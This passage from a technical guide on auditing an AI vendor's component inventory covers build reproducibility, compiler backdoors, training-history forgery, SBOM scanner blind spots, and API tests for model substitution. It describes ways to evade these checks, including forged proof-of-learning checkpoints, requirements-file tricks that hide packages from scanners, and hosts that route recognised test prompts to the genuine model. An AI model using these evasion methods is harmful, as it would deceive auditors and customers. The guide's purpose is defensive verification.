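OSS Rebuild does this for differences such as how an archive compresses its files. Dietrich and colleagues built daleq4py, a tool that applies logical rules and records how it reached each result.

Normalisation makes the test usable, but it also hides any differences the rules remove. A rule that ignores dates carries little risk, but one that ignores whole files could let a malicious file through. So if the tester rebuilds fastserve 0.9.2 and gets an equivalent wheel, they should report it as "equivalent under these rules" and list the rules, rather than call the two files identical.

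### XZ Utils: an archive that differed from its repository

A rebuild starts from a particular copy of the source, and an attacker may have altered that copy. This happened to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, investigated why remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He found a backdoor in the two latest releases of XZ Utils. A contributor had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer and had then hidden malicious code in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. The script that extracted this code and added it to the library was only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source that operating systems such as Debian used for their builds.

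Rebuilding the library from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and the hashes could have matched. Comparing the release archive with the repository at the same version would have shown a difference.

That difference would not have proved malice, because projects that use the same build system as XZ Utils routinely generate scripts when they prepare a release and include them in the archive but not the repository. The malicious script had the name of a standard file, so it would have looked like one of many expected additions. To identify it, a tester would have had to regenerate the standard files, or get clean copies, and read whatever still differed. The comparison would not have revealed the hidden code itself, because that code was in both the archive and the repository.

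Harmless differences of this kind are common enough to make the comparison laborious. *VCAligner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,984 PyPI packages with public repositories. The usual method, finding the repository version by its label, appeared to work for 85% of them. For the other 15%, auditors would have had to examine more than 10.3 million commits. Matching file contents instead of labels reduced the total to under 65,000. The paper's tool also separates files that exist only in the release from files whose contents changed. The XZ script would be in the first group.

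According to a report reposted on longform.social, Lucas Nussbaum announced Debaudit in March 2026, a service that checks Debian's source packages before the binary rebuild. A tester of Northquay's code should compare the repository with the release archive, then compare a build from that archive with the program customers receive.

### Hidden faults in the compiler

Even with clean source, a rebuild can repeat a fault if it uses the claimant's compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack has three steps:

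1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this version and then deletes both changes from the source code.

The compiler's source is now clean, but the compiled version in use still contains the attack and passes it on to every new version. Reading the source of the compiler or the login program doesn't reveal the attack. If Northquay's build service used such a compiler and the tester used a copy of it, both would get the program 90c7…2b1e, with the hidden password in it.

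David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, which needs a second compiler. Let $s$ be the source of the compiler under test, $A$ the program that people use and $T$ the second compiler. Write $T(s)$ for the result of compiling $s$ with $T$. The tester first confirms that $A(s) = A$, meaning that the compiler reproduces itself, and then computes

$$X = T(s), \qquad Y = X(s)$$

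$X$ will normally have different bytes from $A$, because the two compilers translate code differently. But $X$ comes from the same source, so it should behave as $A$ would if $A$ matched that source. In that case, when $X$ compiles $s$, the result $Y$ should be identical to $A$. If $A$ contains a hidden change that is not in $s$, $Y$ will differ from $A$, unless $T$ produces the same hidden change.

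Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate hidden fault, which the method detected. The method's second compiler can have faults, as long as they do not affect this compilation. However, it must be able to compile the source, and the builds must be deterministic. A mismatch can also occur without tampering.

Most testers of AI systems will not have time to do this for every tool. They can at least obtain the compiler from somewhere other than Northquay and name it in the test report. This helps if someone tampered with Northquay's copy, but not if the publisher's own copy contains the fault.

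In *Attestable Build Chain* (2026), Muto and Suzaki also argue that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build without revealing the compromise. They propose recording which files the original build reads, so that outsiders can check whether it used the intended tools and inputs. Their method needs no rebuild, but the tester depends on the system that makes the recording.

### Why retraining rarely gives the same weights

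Training a model is like compiling a program in that the developer starts with data and code and ends with a file. Ideally, a tester would check Northquay's claim that the support tickets produced model 3.0 by training the model again and getting the same root hash, 6a9d…f518, but this rarely works in practice.

Training uses random numbers to set initial values and to shuffle the data. Northquay can record the seed, the number that determines the whole random sequence, so randomness alone is manageable. Arithmetic is harder to control. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision, and the order of addition can change the result. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits,

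$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

In the first line, the computer rounds the 1 away before it subtracts. A graphics processor divides a long sum among thousands of parallel tasks, which may finish in a different order each time. A different processor model or number of machines may also change how the sum is divided. Each difference is usually tiny, but the next training step starts from the altered weights, so the differences can grow over many thousands of steps.

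Common training software has a deterministic setting, which avoids operations whose order varies. This setting usually makes training slower, and the result may still change on a different processor or with a different software version.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Repeating a run that used 1,000 processors for 30 days takes another 720,000 processor-hours. Northquay's case is easier because it further trained another organisation's model, which normally takes far less computation. A tester might be able to repeat that training but have no way to check how the starting model was made.

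Recent research has made it more practical to repeat a training run exactly on different hardware. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer calculates at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results and records which way it rounded values close to a rounding boundary. The tester then follows the same rounding decisions. This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA processor for two models, the larger of which had only 117 million parameters.

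*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a software library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations on every type of hardware. If two parties train the same model and disagree about the result, a protocol narrows the dispute to a small part of the calculation, which a referee with modest computing power can recompute. The referee reaches the right answer if at least one of the parties is honest. An inventory test therefore still requires somebody other than Northquay to repeat the whole training run.

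### Checking parts of a training run

The tester can instead repeat only part of the training, which takes less compute. Developers normally save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken at intervals during a run. The tester loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data up to the next, and compares the result with the developer's saved copy.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a scheme called proof-of-learning. The trainer keeps the checkpoints, the order of the data and the settings. Because exact equality is unlikely, the tester accepts a segment if

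$$\lVert W' - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

where $W_{t+k}$ is the trainer's checkpoint after $k$ steps, $W'$ is the tester's result and $\delta$ is a tolerance for honest differences.

Replaying a random sample of segments, like hashing a sample of a dataset's blocks, can easily miss a small number of discrepancies. A tester who replays ten of 1,000 segments will almost certainly detect a history in which half the segments are false, but has only a 1% chance of selecting a single false segment.

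The tolerance creates another weakness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that someone who has a finished model can invent a training history for it with less computation than real training takes. The forger creates checkpoints closer together than $\delta$ and slightly alters the data so that replaying each segment hardly moves the weights, which keeps every result within the tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), a group that included some of the scheme's inventors, found further attacks and concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how training works.

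*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the claim about data more directly. Models briefly memorise recent training examples, so a checkpoint usually predicts them better than similar examples it was not trained on. If Northquay claims that a segment used support tickets, the tester can measure whether the model's predictions of those tickets improved over that segment. If Northquay used customer emails instead, the improvement should be weak or missing.

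They also have the trainer commit to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to choose starting weights or a data order that would support a false account of the training. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those they knew of from proof-of-learning research, but the language models were much smaller than today's leading ones. It would also be much harder to detect a few examples added to the training data, such as those that plant a backdoor, than to detect that a whole dataset had been replaced.

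All these methods require access to the training data, code and checkpoints. An outsider who has only a delivered copy of Northquay's model cannot use any of them, so the inventory's account of the model's training remains unverified. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could use them if Northquay kept the records.

### The 2026 AIBOM reproducibility studies

Two 2026 papers by the same four researchers report reproducibility of nearly 99% for systems that create AI bills of materials. Neither result means that anyone retrained a large model and got the same weights.

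*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* reports a 98.7% match between original and recreated software environments, meaning the operating system files, libraries and other programs that an analysis needs. The researchers recreated the environments at four secure sites for analysing sensitive data and compared the hashes of the components. The mismatches came from system libraries that the original inventory had not recorded and whose versions had changed.

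In a further test, three of four sites got bit-identical containers. The fourth blocked the outside service that the system used to look up hashes. The containers came from stored images confirmed by hash, so the match shows that three sites could restore the same image, not that anyone could build it from its declared source.

The description of the setting is not entirely consistent. The methods section describes a simulated environment and one workflow, a model for predicting cancer outcomes, but the evaluation section mentions sites that included parts of Britain's National Health Service as well as a simulated one. The researchers also tested their own tool, so the test was not independent.

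The second paper, by Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, reports a score of 98.6%. The score combines how well the outputs, the software environment and the findings about vulnerabilities match when someone runs an analysis again. The separate results are more informative:

| What the researchers compared | Match |
|---|---|
| Outputs, byte for byte | 96.4% |
| Outputs, within a small numerical tolerance | 98.6% |
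| Software environment | 100% |
| Findings about vulnerabilities | 100% |

The benchmark covered three pipelines: anonymizing data, processing data and training conventional statistical models. The limitations section refers to five workloads, some of which used graphics processors. The results table gives percentages without the number of replays, so readers cannot tell whether 96.4% is based on dozens of outputs or thousands.

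ReproZip, an existing tool that packages an analysis so that others can rerun it, reached 72.1% for byte-identical outputs on the same pipelines. Radanliev and colleagues ran that comparison themselves and caution that the tools have different purposes. They provide instructions for outside teams to repeat the work but report no results from such a team.

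## Does the component list match what is running?

Even if Northquay's server program comes from its declared source, it is only one of many files on the server. The program loads fastserve, the libraries fastserve needs, parts of the operating system and the model. Suppose the inventory for version 3.0 lists 180 components. To test that inventory, the tester lists the components of the running chatbot and compares the two lists.

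The two lists will almost certainly differ, even if Northquay is honest. Some differences arise because the two parties made their lists at different stages of the software's life, and others because their tools make mistakes.

### Lists from different stages

CISA and its German counterpart, the BSI, distinguish six types of SBOM by stage. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, summarise the definitions. Each type has a blind spot:

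| Type | What its author examines | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The plan for the software | Whether anyone followed the plan |
| Source | The source code and project files | What the build adds or leaves out |
| Build | The build while it runs | Files that someone adds afterwards |
| Analyzed | The finished program, package or image | Details that the build erased, and parts that the program fetches later |
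| Deployed | The software on a particular system | Whether the program uses it |
| Runtime | The program while it runs | Code that did not run during the observation |

Northquay's build adds crashnote, so a source list omits it even if the generator works perfectly. Conversely, a library that developers use only for testing appears in the source list but not in the finished package. Balliu, Baudry and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of Producing Software Bill of Materials for Java*, point out that a build may also remove redundant dependencies, so a list made later won't include them. A runtime list describes the program on one machine, so a tester facing many servers has to decide how many to sample.

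The stage can change a tool's results a great deal. Plate (2023), in *SBOM vs. SBOM*, ran three open-source generators on part of Eclipse Steady, a program written in Java. He works for Endor Labs, a company that sells supply-chain security products, and did not name the tools. The table gives their recall, the share of the program's real components that each tool identified correctly:

| What the tool examined | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
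|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, just downloaded | 6% | 75% | 100% |
| The same folder after the build | 44% | 75% | 100% |
| The published container image | 55% | 91% | Cannot examine images |

Tool C's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because it mainly shows that two Maven plugins agree. Tool C is a plugin for Maven, the program that built the software, and Plate's list of real components came from another Maven plugin.

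### What counts as a component

Official bodies don't agree on what belongs in the list. On Reichmann and colleagues' reading, code that a program loads while running is a component under the BSI's guideline but not under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. System libraries count under the 2021 US executive order on cybersecurity but not under the definition from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency.

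Reichmann and colleagues propose a security-based definition of a component. It covers any part from outside the project that could introduce a vulnerability because the supplier ships it as executable code or because it runs with the product. They exclude external services, such as Northquay's translation API, because these add no code to the product.

The tools also apply their own definitions of a component. Cdxgen, a widely used generator, leaves out a built-in list of Python packages that includes pip, the standard installer. If pip is missing from Northquay's inventory, the server may not have it, or the generator may have filtered it out. The tester should therefore choose a definition before counting and find out which one Northquay used.

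### How accurate are the generators?

The early studies are now mainly useful as history, because the tools have changed. In 2023, Balliu and colleagues ran six generators on 26 Java projects. Of the 156 runs, 37 failed or gave an empty list. The researchers compared the other 119 lists with Maven's record of each project's dependencies and required both name and version to match exactly.

On average, the best generator, Build-Info-Go, listed 87% of the actual components (recall), and 94% of the components it listed were correct (precision). OpenRewrite had the highest precision, 96%, but only 39% recall, because it leaves out test libraries by default. Balliu and colleagues counted those libraries because a malicious one could interfere with the build. A tester who cares only about the running system would not count them, so some of the low scores result from the decision to include test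 libraries.

Other errors were plain mistakes. For one project, a generator called jbom listed 125 dependencies, of which 29 were correct. It often recorded the wrong version, or copied a placeholder such as "${guava.version}" from the project file without replacing it with the version number.

In 2024, Yu, Song and colleagues, in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, compared four generators on 7,876 projects in nine languages. They had no reference list for so many projects, so they measured how far each pair of tools agreed:

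$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two tools' lists, and $J$ is the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. The value of $J$ was low for most projects.

Yu and colleagues then ran a smaller test on Python, the main language of AI software. Python developers often list the packages they need in a file called requirements.txt. The researchers had pip simulate an installation from these files and treated the packages it would have installed as the correct list.

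| Generator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 74% | 73% |
| Trivy | 25% | 10% |
| Syft | 25% | 10% |
| GitHub Dependency Graph | 13% | 8% |

The scores were low partly because requirements.txt files often list only the packages that developers chose themselves. About 74% of the Python dependencies in the study were indirect, meaning that another package required them. Trivy and Syft also skipped any package without an exact version number, and only 46% of the packages in these files had one.

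*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) argues that the fault lies in the tools' input, not the tools. Many package managers can write a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. Given lock files from 2,414 projects in four languages, Trivy and Syft produced accurate and consistent lists. But Zhou and colleagues judged accuracy against the same lock files, so the result shows that the tools read these files well, not that the files describe the running program. If Northquay's build adds crashnote after the package manager has finished, the lock file will omit it too.

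### Published inventories and planted components

In all these studies, the researchers generated the lists themselves. *JBomAudit*, a 2025 study by Xiao, Kirat and colleagues, instead checked SBOMs that Java developers had published, which is closer to a tester's task. The team unpacked the software that accompanied 25,882 of these SBOMs and compared its dependencies with those each SBOM listed.

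| | SBOMs that omit direct dependencies | SBOMs that list wrong dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Number (share) | 7,907 (31%) | 19,404 (75%) |
| Average number of such errors per SBOM | 6.18 | 4.45 |
| Share of these dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 4.97% | 0.28% |
| Effect on vulnerability scanning | 507 vulnerabilities overlooked | 105 alerts about absent components |

Xiao and colleagues reported errors to 13 project maintainers. Seven acknowledged the errors, and six of those seven had already corrected them. This suggests mistakes more than concealment, at least among those who replied.

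There is no comparable figure for Python. The team looked at more than 1,000 projects that use other package systems, including pip, and found no SBOMs published by the developers.

Reichmann and colleagues took a third approach, planting known components in test programs. They wrote small packages that only print their own name and version, and included them in the programs in many different ways. Running each program showed exactly what it contained. They ran five generators on each of 45 tests in Python, Java, Go, PHP, Rust and C, for a total of 225 runs.

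| How the component enters | What the five generators found |
|---|---|
| A package manager installs it | Most tests passed, often with extra entries that did not belong. Trivy and Syft missed Python packages without an exact version. |
| A developer copies its source file into the project | None found it. |
| The compiler builds it into the program | Cdxgen and Syft found it in Java. Nobody found it in the other languages tested. |
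| The program calls the operating system's C library | None found it. |
| The system links it when the program starts | Only cdxgen and Syft found any. |
| The program loads it as a plugin | All found the Go plugin, and cdxgen and Syft also found the Java one. |

This is the most useful of the studies for planning a test, because it connects each blind spot to a cause. The researchers left out container images and indirect dependencies, and they used the tools' default settings. Some tools have deeper modes that may find more, but some of those modes run code from the project they examine, so the tester should use them only on an isolated machine.

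A failed scan can produce an empty component list, the same result as a successful scan of software with no outside components. When a required file was missing, the generator ORT stopped with an error, while other generators produced an empty list. A comment in the code of cdxgen, another generator, reads "Some SBOM is better than no SBOM". The tester should treat an empty list as a failed run unless separate evidence shows that the software has no outside components.

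### Hiding a package from a scanner

Yu and colleagues also showed that an attacker could exploit these parsing errors. Pip accepts more ways of writing requirements.txt than the scanners can parse. For example, a backslash at the end of a line continues the entry on the next line. The researchers used backslashes to spread a request for version 1.19.2 of numpy, a popular mathematics library, over three lines. Pip reads this correctly, but Trivy, Syft and GitHub's tool reported nothing, and Microsoft's tool reported version 1.25.2.

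All four tools missed a package when the requirements file pointed pip to a second requirements file, a package stored on the same machine or a web address. A dishonest supplier could request a package in one of these ways, run a reputable scanner and sign the incomplete list it produced.

Unusual syntax is not evidence of dishonesty, though. More than 50 files in the study's collection pointed pip to another requirements file, and a similar number installed packages directly from a version-control system. Yu and colleagues recommend having the package manager simulate the installation and record the result. A tester with a delivered copy can examine the installed packages directly, regardless of how the developer specified them.

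### Observing the running system

*Classport* (2025), which presents a tool for observing Java dependencies while a program runs, notes that most SBOM tools read project files at build time and so can't tell whether the program loads a dependency. To find out, the tester collects four kinds of evidence from the chatbot:

1. **Installed packages.** The operating system's package manager and pip each report the names and versions of the packages they installed.
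2. **Files in the image.** A container image consists of layers, each of which adds, changes or deletes files. The tester unpacks every layer and looks for program files that no package record mentions. A file that a later layer deletes is still in the earlier one.
3. **Loaded libraries and modules.** Linux keeps a map of the files that each running program has loaded into memory, and Python keeps a table of the modules it has imported. The tester saves both repeatedly, and logs new programs as they start in case a short-lived one ends between two readings.
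4. **Hashes.** The tester hashes each file from the first three steps and compares the result with the same version from a public registry.

The hashes matter because someone could alter fastserve without changing its name or version, and pip would still report version 0.9.2. Python packages normally come with a list of their files' hashes, but whoever altered the library could have altered that list too. Some files, such as those that Python compiles on the machine, will have no match in the registry.

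The tester has to use the chatbot while recording, because programs often load a library only when they need it. A script could send messages in every supported language, attach each type of file, send a malformed request, cause an error and restart the server. The test can still miss libraries that are rarely loaded. If only one message in a thousand makes the program load a certain library, there is about a 5% chance that none of 3,000 random messages will. Deliberately varied messages do better than random ones, but only for features that the tester knows about.

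Loaded files also don't show every component. When a compiler has built a library into the server program, the memory map shows only the program. If Northquay controls the machine, it could falsify what the tester sees there, though a hardware-signed report can confirm the parts of the software that the hardware measured.

### The Endor Labs case

In *How to Quickly Measure SBOM Accuracy for Maven Projects (for Free)*, Plate (2023) included a running program in a second comparison for Endor Labs. He used the Spring PetClinic, a sample Java application with 105 expected components, of which 99 are needed to compile it and the other six only when it runs.

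Jbom gave the same result whether it examined the packaged file or the running program, so runtime observation added nothing here. But the application carries all its libraries in a single file, which makes it about the simplest case. An AI service that fetches parts from elsewhere would be a harder test.

Most mismatches were about names. Plate compared components by package URL, a standard identifier that includes a package's type, name and version. Jbom listed 95 components but gave no package URL for 61 of them, so at most 34 of the 105 expected components could count as found. It had recorded hashes for those 61, which somebody could have used to look them up. Syft found many libraries but guessed part of their identifiers wrong. Trivy missed only one of the 105 components when it examined the container image, because it gave that component the wrong group name.

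Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary inventories are unreliable, but Plate published his script and data, so others can repeat the comparison.

### Components that AI systems load late

Reichmann and colleagues use the term sideloading for code that a program loads by itself while running. In their example, Autodesk warned in 2020 that altered scene files could load a malicious plugin into its 3ds Max design software. In normal operation, AI systems often load parts while running, and some of these parts are not code.

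| Part | What it does | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour and leaves the main weights file untouched | The hash of each adapter and the requests that use it |
| Model fetched at start-up | Often a secondary model, such as one that screens messages for abuse | The hash of the downloaded files, their source and the exact version |
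| System prompt | Instructions that the program places before every user's message | The full text and its hash |
| Plugin | Code that adds a feature | The hash of each file, before and after any update |
| Tool server | A separate program that lets the model take actions, such as looking up an order | Its address and version, and the description it gives the model of each tool |

Suppose the main weights of quay-chat-8b match the inventory, but the server adds an adapter when it answers questions about refunds. The hash check passes, yet customers who ask about refunds are talking to a different model from the one listed.

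Labels such as "latest" cause a similar problem. If the server downloads its abuse filter by label, a restart can bring in a new filter even though Northquay has released nothing. The tester can start the server twice, several days apart, and compare the hashes. The tester can also delete the stored downloads and start a copy without internet access. If the copy fails to start, the error message often names the file it was trying to fetch.

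Reichmann and colleagues' definition of a component excludes prompts, because they are not executable, and tool servers that another company runs. That makes sense for tracking vulnerable libraries, but a new prompt can change a chatbot's answers more than a new library does. The tester can list these items separately to avoid distorting the component count. If a prompt includes the date or the customer's name, the tester should hash only the fixed part, or the hash will change with every message. With an outside tool server, the tester can save the tool descriptions but can't tell when the code behind them changes.

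### Comparing the two lists

Suppose the tester's list for Northquay's chatbot has 200 components, and 160 of them match an entry among the inventory's 180. Measured against the tester's list, the inventory scores

$$\text{precision} = \frac{160}{180} \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{160}{200} = 0.80$$

The tester confirmed 89% of the components Northquay listed, and Northquay listed 80% of the components the tester found. Neither figure measures how well the inventory matches what is actually running, because the tester's list may also contain errors and gaps.

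A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many components both lists miss. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. For the chatbot, the tester found 160 of the inventory's 180 components, or 89%. If the tester also found 89% of all the components, the total is

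$$\hat{N} = \frac{180 \times 200}{160} = 225$$

The two lists together contain 180 + 200 − 160 = 220 different components, so about five would be missing from both.

This estimate assumes that a component's presence in one list makes it no more likely to be in the other. Software lists rarely meet that condition, because scanners that read the same package records tend to miss the same components. The overlap will then be too large, and because the estimate divides by the overlap, it will be too low.

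For example, suppose the chatbot also contains 40 pieces of copied source code, which neither party's tools can detect. The lists and the estimate of 225 stay the same, but the true total is 265. This gap is realistic because no generator in Reichmann and colleagues' tests detected copied code.

It's better to check the list against a different kind of evidence than to switch to another scanner, which may not help much. In Yu and colleagues' Python test, Trivy and Syft had identical precision and recall, and both skipped packages without an exact version. If Northquay made its list from a lock file, the tester could start from the files the program loads and search the program itself for traces of known libraries.

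### The Trivy compromise

Security is another reason to use more than one tool. Trivy, the scanner used in several of these studies, was the target of the attack that investigators suspect led to the LiteLLM breach. InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers published a malicious release, version 0.69.4, on 19 March 2026. Reichmann and colleagues had tested version 0.69.3.

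Aqua Security (2026), which makes Trivy, confirmed the attack. It said attackers obtained credentials, kept some access after the company's early, incomplete attempt to contain them, and used that access to distribute malicious files.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes compromised Trivy images on Docker Hub, the company's registry. Users who downloaded versions 0.69.4, 0.69.5 or 0.69.6, or the version labelled "latest", between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March may have exposed cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets. Docker and Aqua Security removed these images on the morning of 23 March.

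These accounts describe stolen secrets rather than falsified component lists, but whoever controls a scanner could also make it omit a component. A second, unrelated tool would give the tester a chance of noticing the omission, but it would not prevent the theft of secrets. To prevent that, the tester should run scanners on a machine with no credentials or internet access, and should select the scanner version by its hash rather than by the "latest" tag, which can change.

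### Finding the cause of each discrepancy

The two lists for Northquay's chatbot disagree about 60 entries, of which 20 are only in the inventory and 40 only in the tester's list. The tester should find the cause of each before counting it against Northquay. Suppose the investigation gives these results:

| Cause | Only in the inventory | Only in the tester's list | Does it count against Northquay? |
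|---|---|---|---|
| Naming: both parties found the component but named it differently | 12 | 12 | No |
| Unused code: test libraries that the build leaves out | 5 | 0 | Not if Northquay said it made the list from source |
| Error by the tester's tools | 2 | 8 | No |
| Error in the inventory: an outdated entry or an omission | 1 | 20 | Yes |

Naming problems are common. In Reichmann and colleagues' study, different generators gave the same Java package three different names. The tester can match files by hash, then compare package URLs, then check the remaining entries by hand.

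The tester's tools missed two libraries that the inventory lists correctly. The tester found both by searching the image for them by name. The tools also reported eight things that are not components. Reichmann and colleagues saw false reports like these too, for example when Trivy listed lock files as applications.

After these corrections, the chatbot has 194 known components, and the inventory lists 174 of them. Its precision rises to 174/180, or 0.97, and its recall to 174/194, or 0.90. The remaining problems are 20 omissions, including crashnote, and one outdated entry.

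The capture-recapture estimate changes as well. The tester should leave out the two libraries found only by following the inventory, because that search was not independent. The tester's own list then has 192 real components, and 172 of them match the inventory:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{174 \times 192}{172} \approx 194$$

The corrected estimate equals the number of components already known, so it no longer implies that five are missing. The earlier estimate did so because naming differences and false entries had made the overlap look too small. The corrected estimate still can't account for components that neither party's methods can detect.

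A component that Northquay ships as executable code but leaves out of the inventory counts as an omission even if the chatbot never uses it. An omitted component does not necessarily put customers at risk, however. Zhou and colleagues checked a set of vulnerability alerts by hand and found that 92.0% were false, mainly because the program never called the vulnerable code. Analyzing which functions the program calls removed 61.9% of the false alerts. So if crashnote has a known flaw, the tester can report that the inventory omits a vulnerable library, but needs further evidence to say that an attacker could exploit the flaw in this chatbot.

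## What can be checked when a model is reachable only through an API?

Suppose customers can reach quay-chat-8b only through an API. The inventory lists the model and its version, 3.0, but the tester sees only the text the API returns and has no file to hash. Northquay could be running the listed model, or it could have replaced it with a quantized copy or a different model that costs less to run. Researchers call such a replacement model substitution. Companies that host other developers' open models could do the same.

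Asking a model what it is can't confirm which model is behind the API. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could name their family or developer but rarely gave correct details such as their size. A hidden instruction that began "You are LLaMA" also led other companies' models to misidentify themselves.

Comparing answers word for word fails too. A model generates each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token. Even then, Cai and colleagues never got exact matches between API services and their own copies of two models over 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

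### The two-sample test

The tester can instead compare many answers at once and ask whether both sets could have come from the same model. This requires a trusted copy. If Northquay publishes the weights of version 3.0, the tester can make one:

1. Download the weights, check their hash against the inventory and run them on the tester's own machine.
2. Use the same temperature, answer length and system prompt as the API. If Northquay adds a system prompt that the tester doesn't have, honest answers will differ as well.
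3. Send the same prompts to both copies, several times each, using an ordinary customer account for the API.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of answers are, and work out how often a gap that large would arise by chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed this approach for language models. Their preferred measure takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the distance between the trusted copy $P$ and the API $Q$ is

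$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average for two from the API, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average for one of each. Suppose these averages are 9.0, 9.4 and 8.1. Then $D$ = 9.0 + 9.4 − 16.2 = 2.2, so answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources.

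To see whether a $D$ of 2.2 is unusual, the tester pools the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates $D$, repeating this 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give 2.2 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia article fragments as prompts and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source. They set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median power, the share of real changes it detected, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made). It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between different models except some within Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%.

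"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and for one model, their answers differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

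These failures don't prove that anyone substituted a model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from the reference weights, which could happen if the service used a lower temperature than the one requested. The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, since Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The researchers say they did not share the work with any host before publication, and they released their code so others can repeat the method.

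### When output tests fail

Cai and colleagues looked at what a dishonest host could do to avoid detection.

| What the host does | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Serves a quantized copy | Programs trained to tell the two copies' text apart were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same approach was about 98% accurate for different models. |
| Sends only some requests to the substitute | With 20% of answers from a quantized copy, the two-sample test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. |
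| Recognises well-known test prompts and sends them to the real model | Tests that rely on those prompts pass. |
| Doesn't disclose its temperature | A low benchmark score could be due to the temperature or to another model. |

On smaller models, the two-sample test's power to detect quantization stayed below 20% even when the host used the quantized copy for every request. This is far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported, so a tester shouldn't assume that either figure applies to quay-chat-8b. The tester can measure the power directly by quantizing the trusted copy and counting how often the test detects the change. If the test detects it in only 30 of 100 trials, a pass is weak evidence that the host isn't using a quantized copy, and the test report should include the detection rate.

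A tester can make test prompts harder for the host to recognise by writing new ones that look like customers' messages. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes trivial everyday questions with one-token answers, on the grounds that a host would struggle to single them out.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Testers can use them to detect much smaller changes than they could from the text alone, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software evidence. But log probabilities vary slightly with hardware and software even when the model is the same, and the tester still needs the weights for comparison. A host can also stop providing them. In March 2025, four of the eleven services in the study returned none.

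### Newer tests and honest variation

Honest hosts may run the same model with different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these choices from model substitution.

The method scores each answer by how much it would surprise the claimed model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

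Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, which is higher for less likely tokens, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the average and variance of the surprise the model itself would produce at that point. A host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute's answers are more likely to stand out individually. The tester therefore finds the temperature that brings the whole batch closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. This count is compared with a limit set by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

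On 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The company based that classification on the hosts' documentation and a short probe, so some endpoints may be misclassified. The next table shows the statistical power when 10% of answers came from a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B and users left the settings at their defaults. The company created these mixtures itself rather than finding them at real hosts.

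| Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
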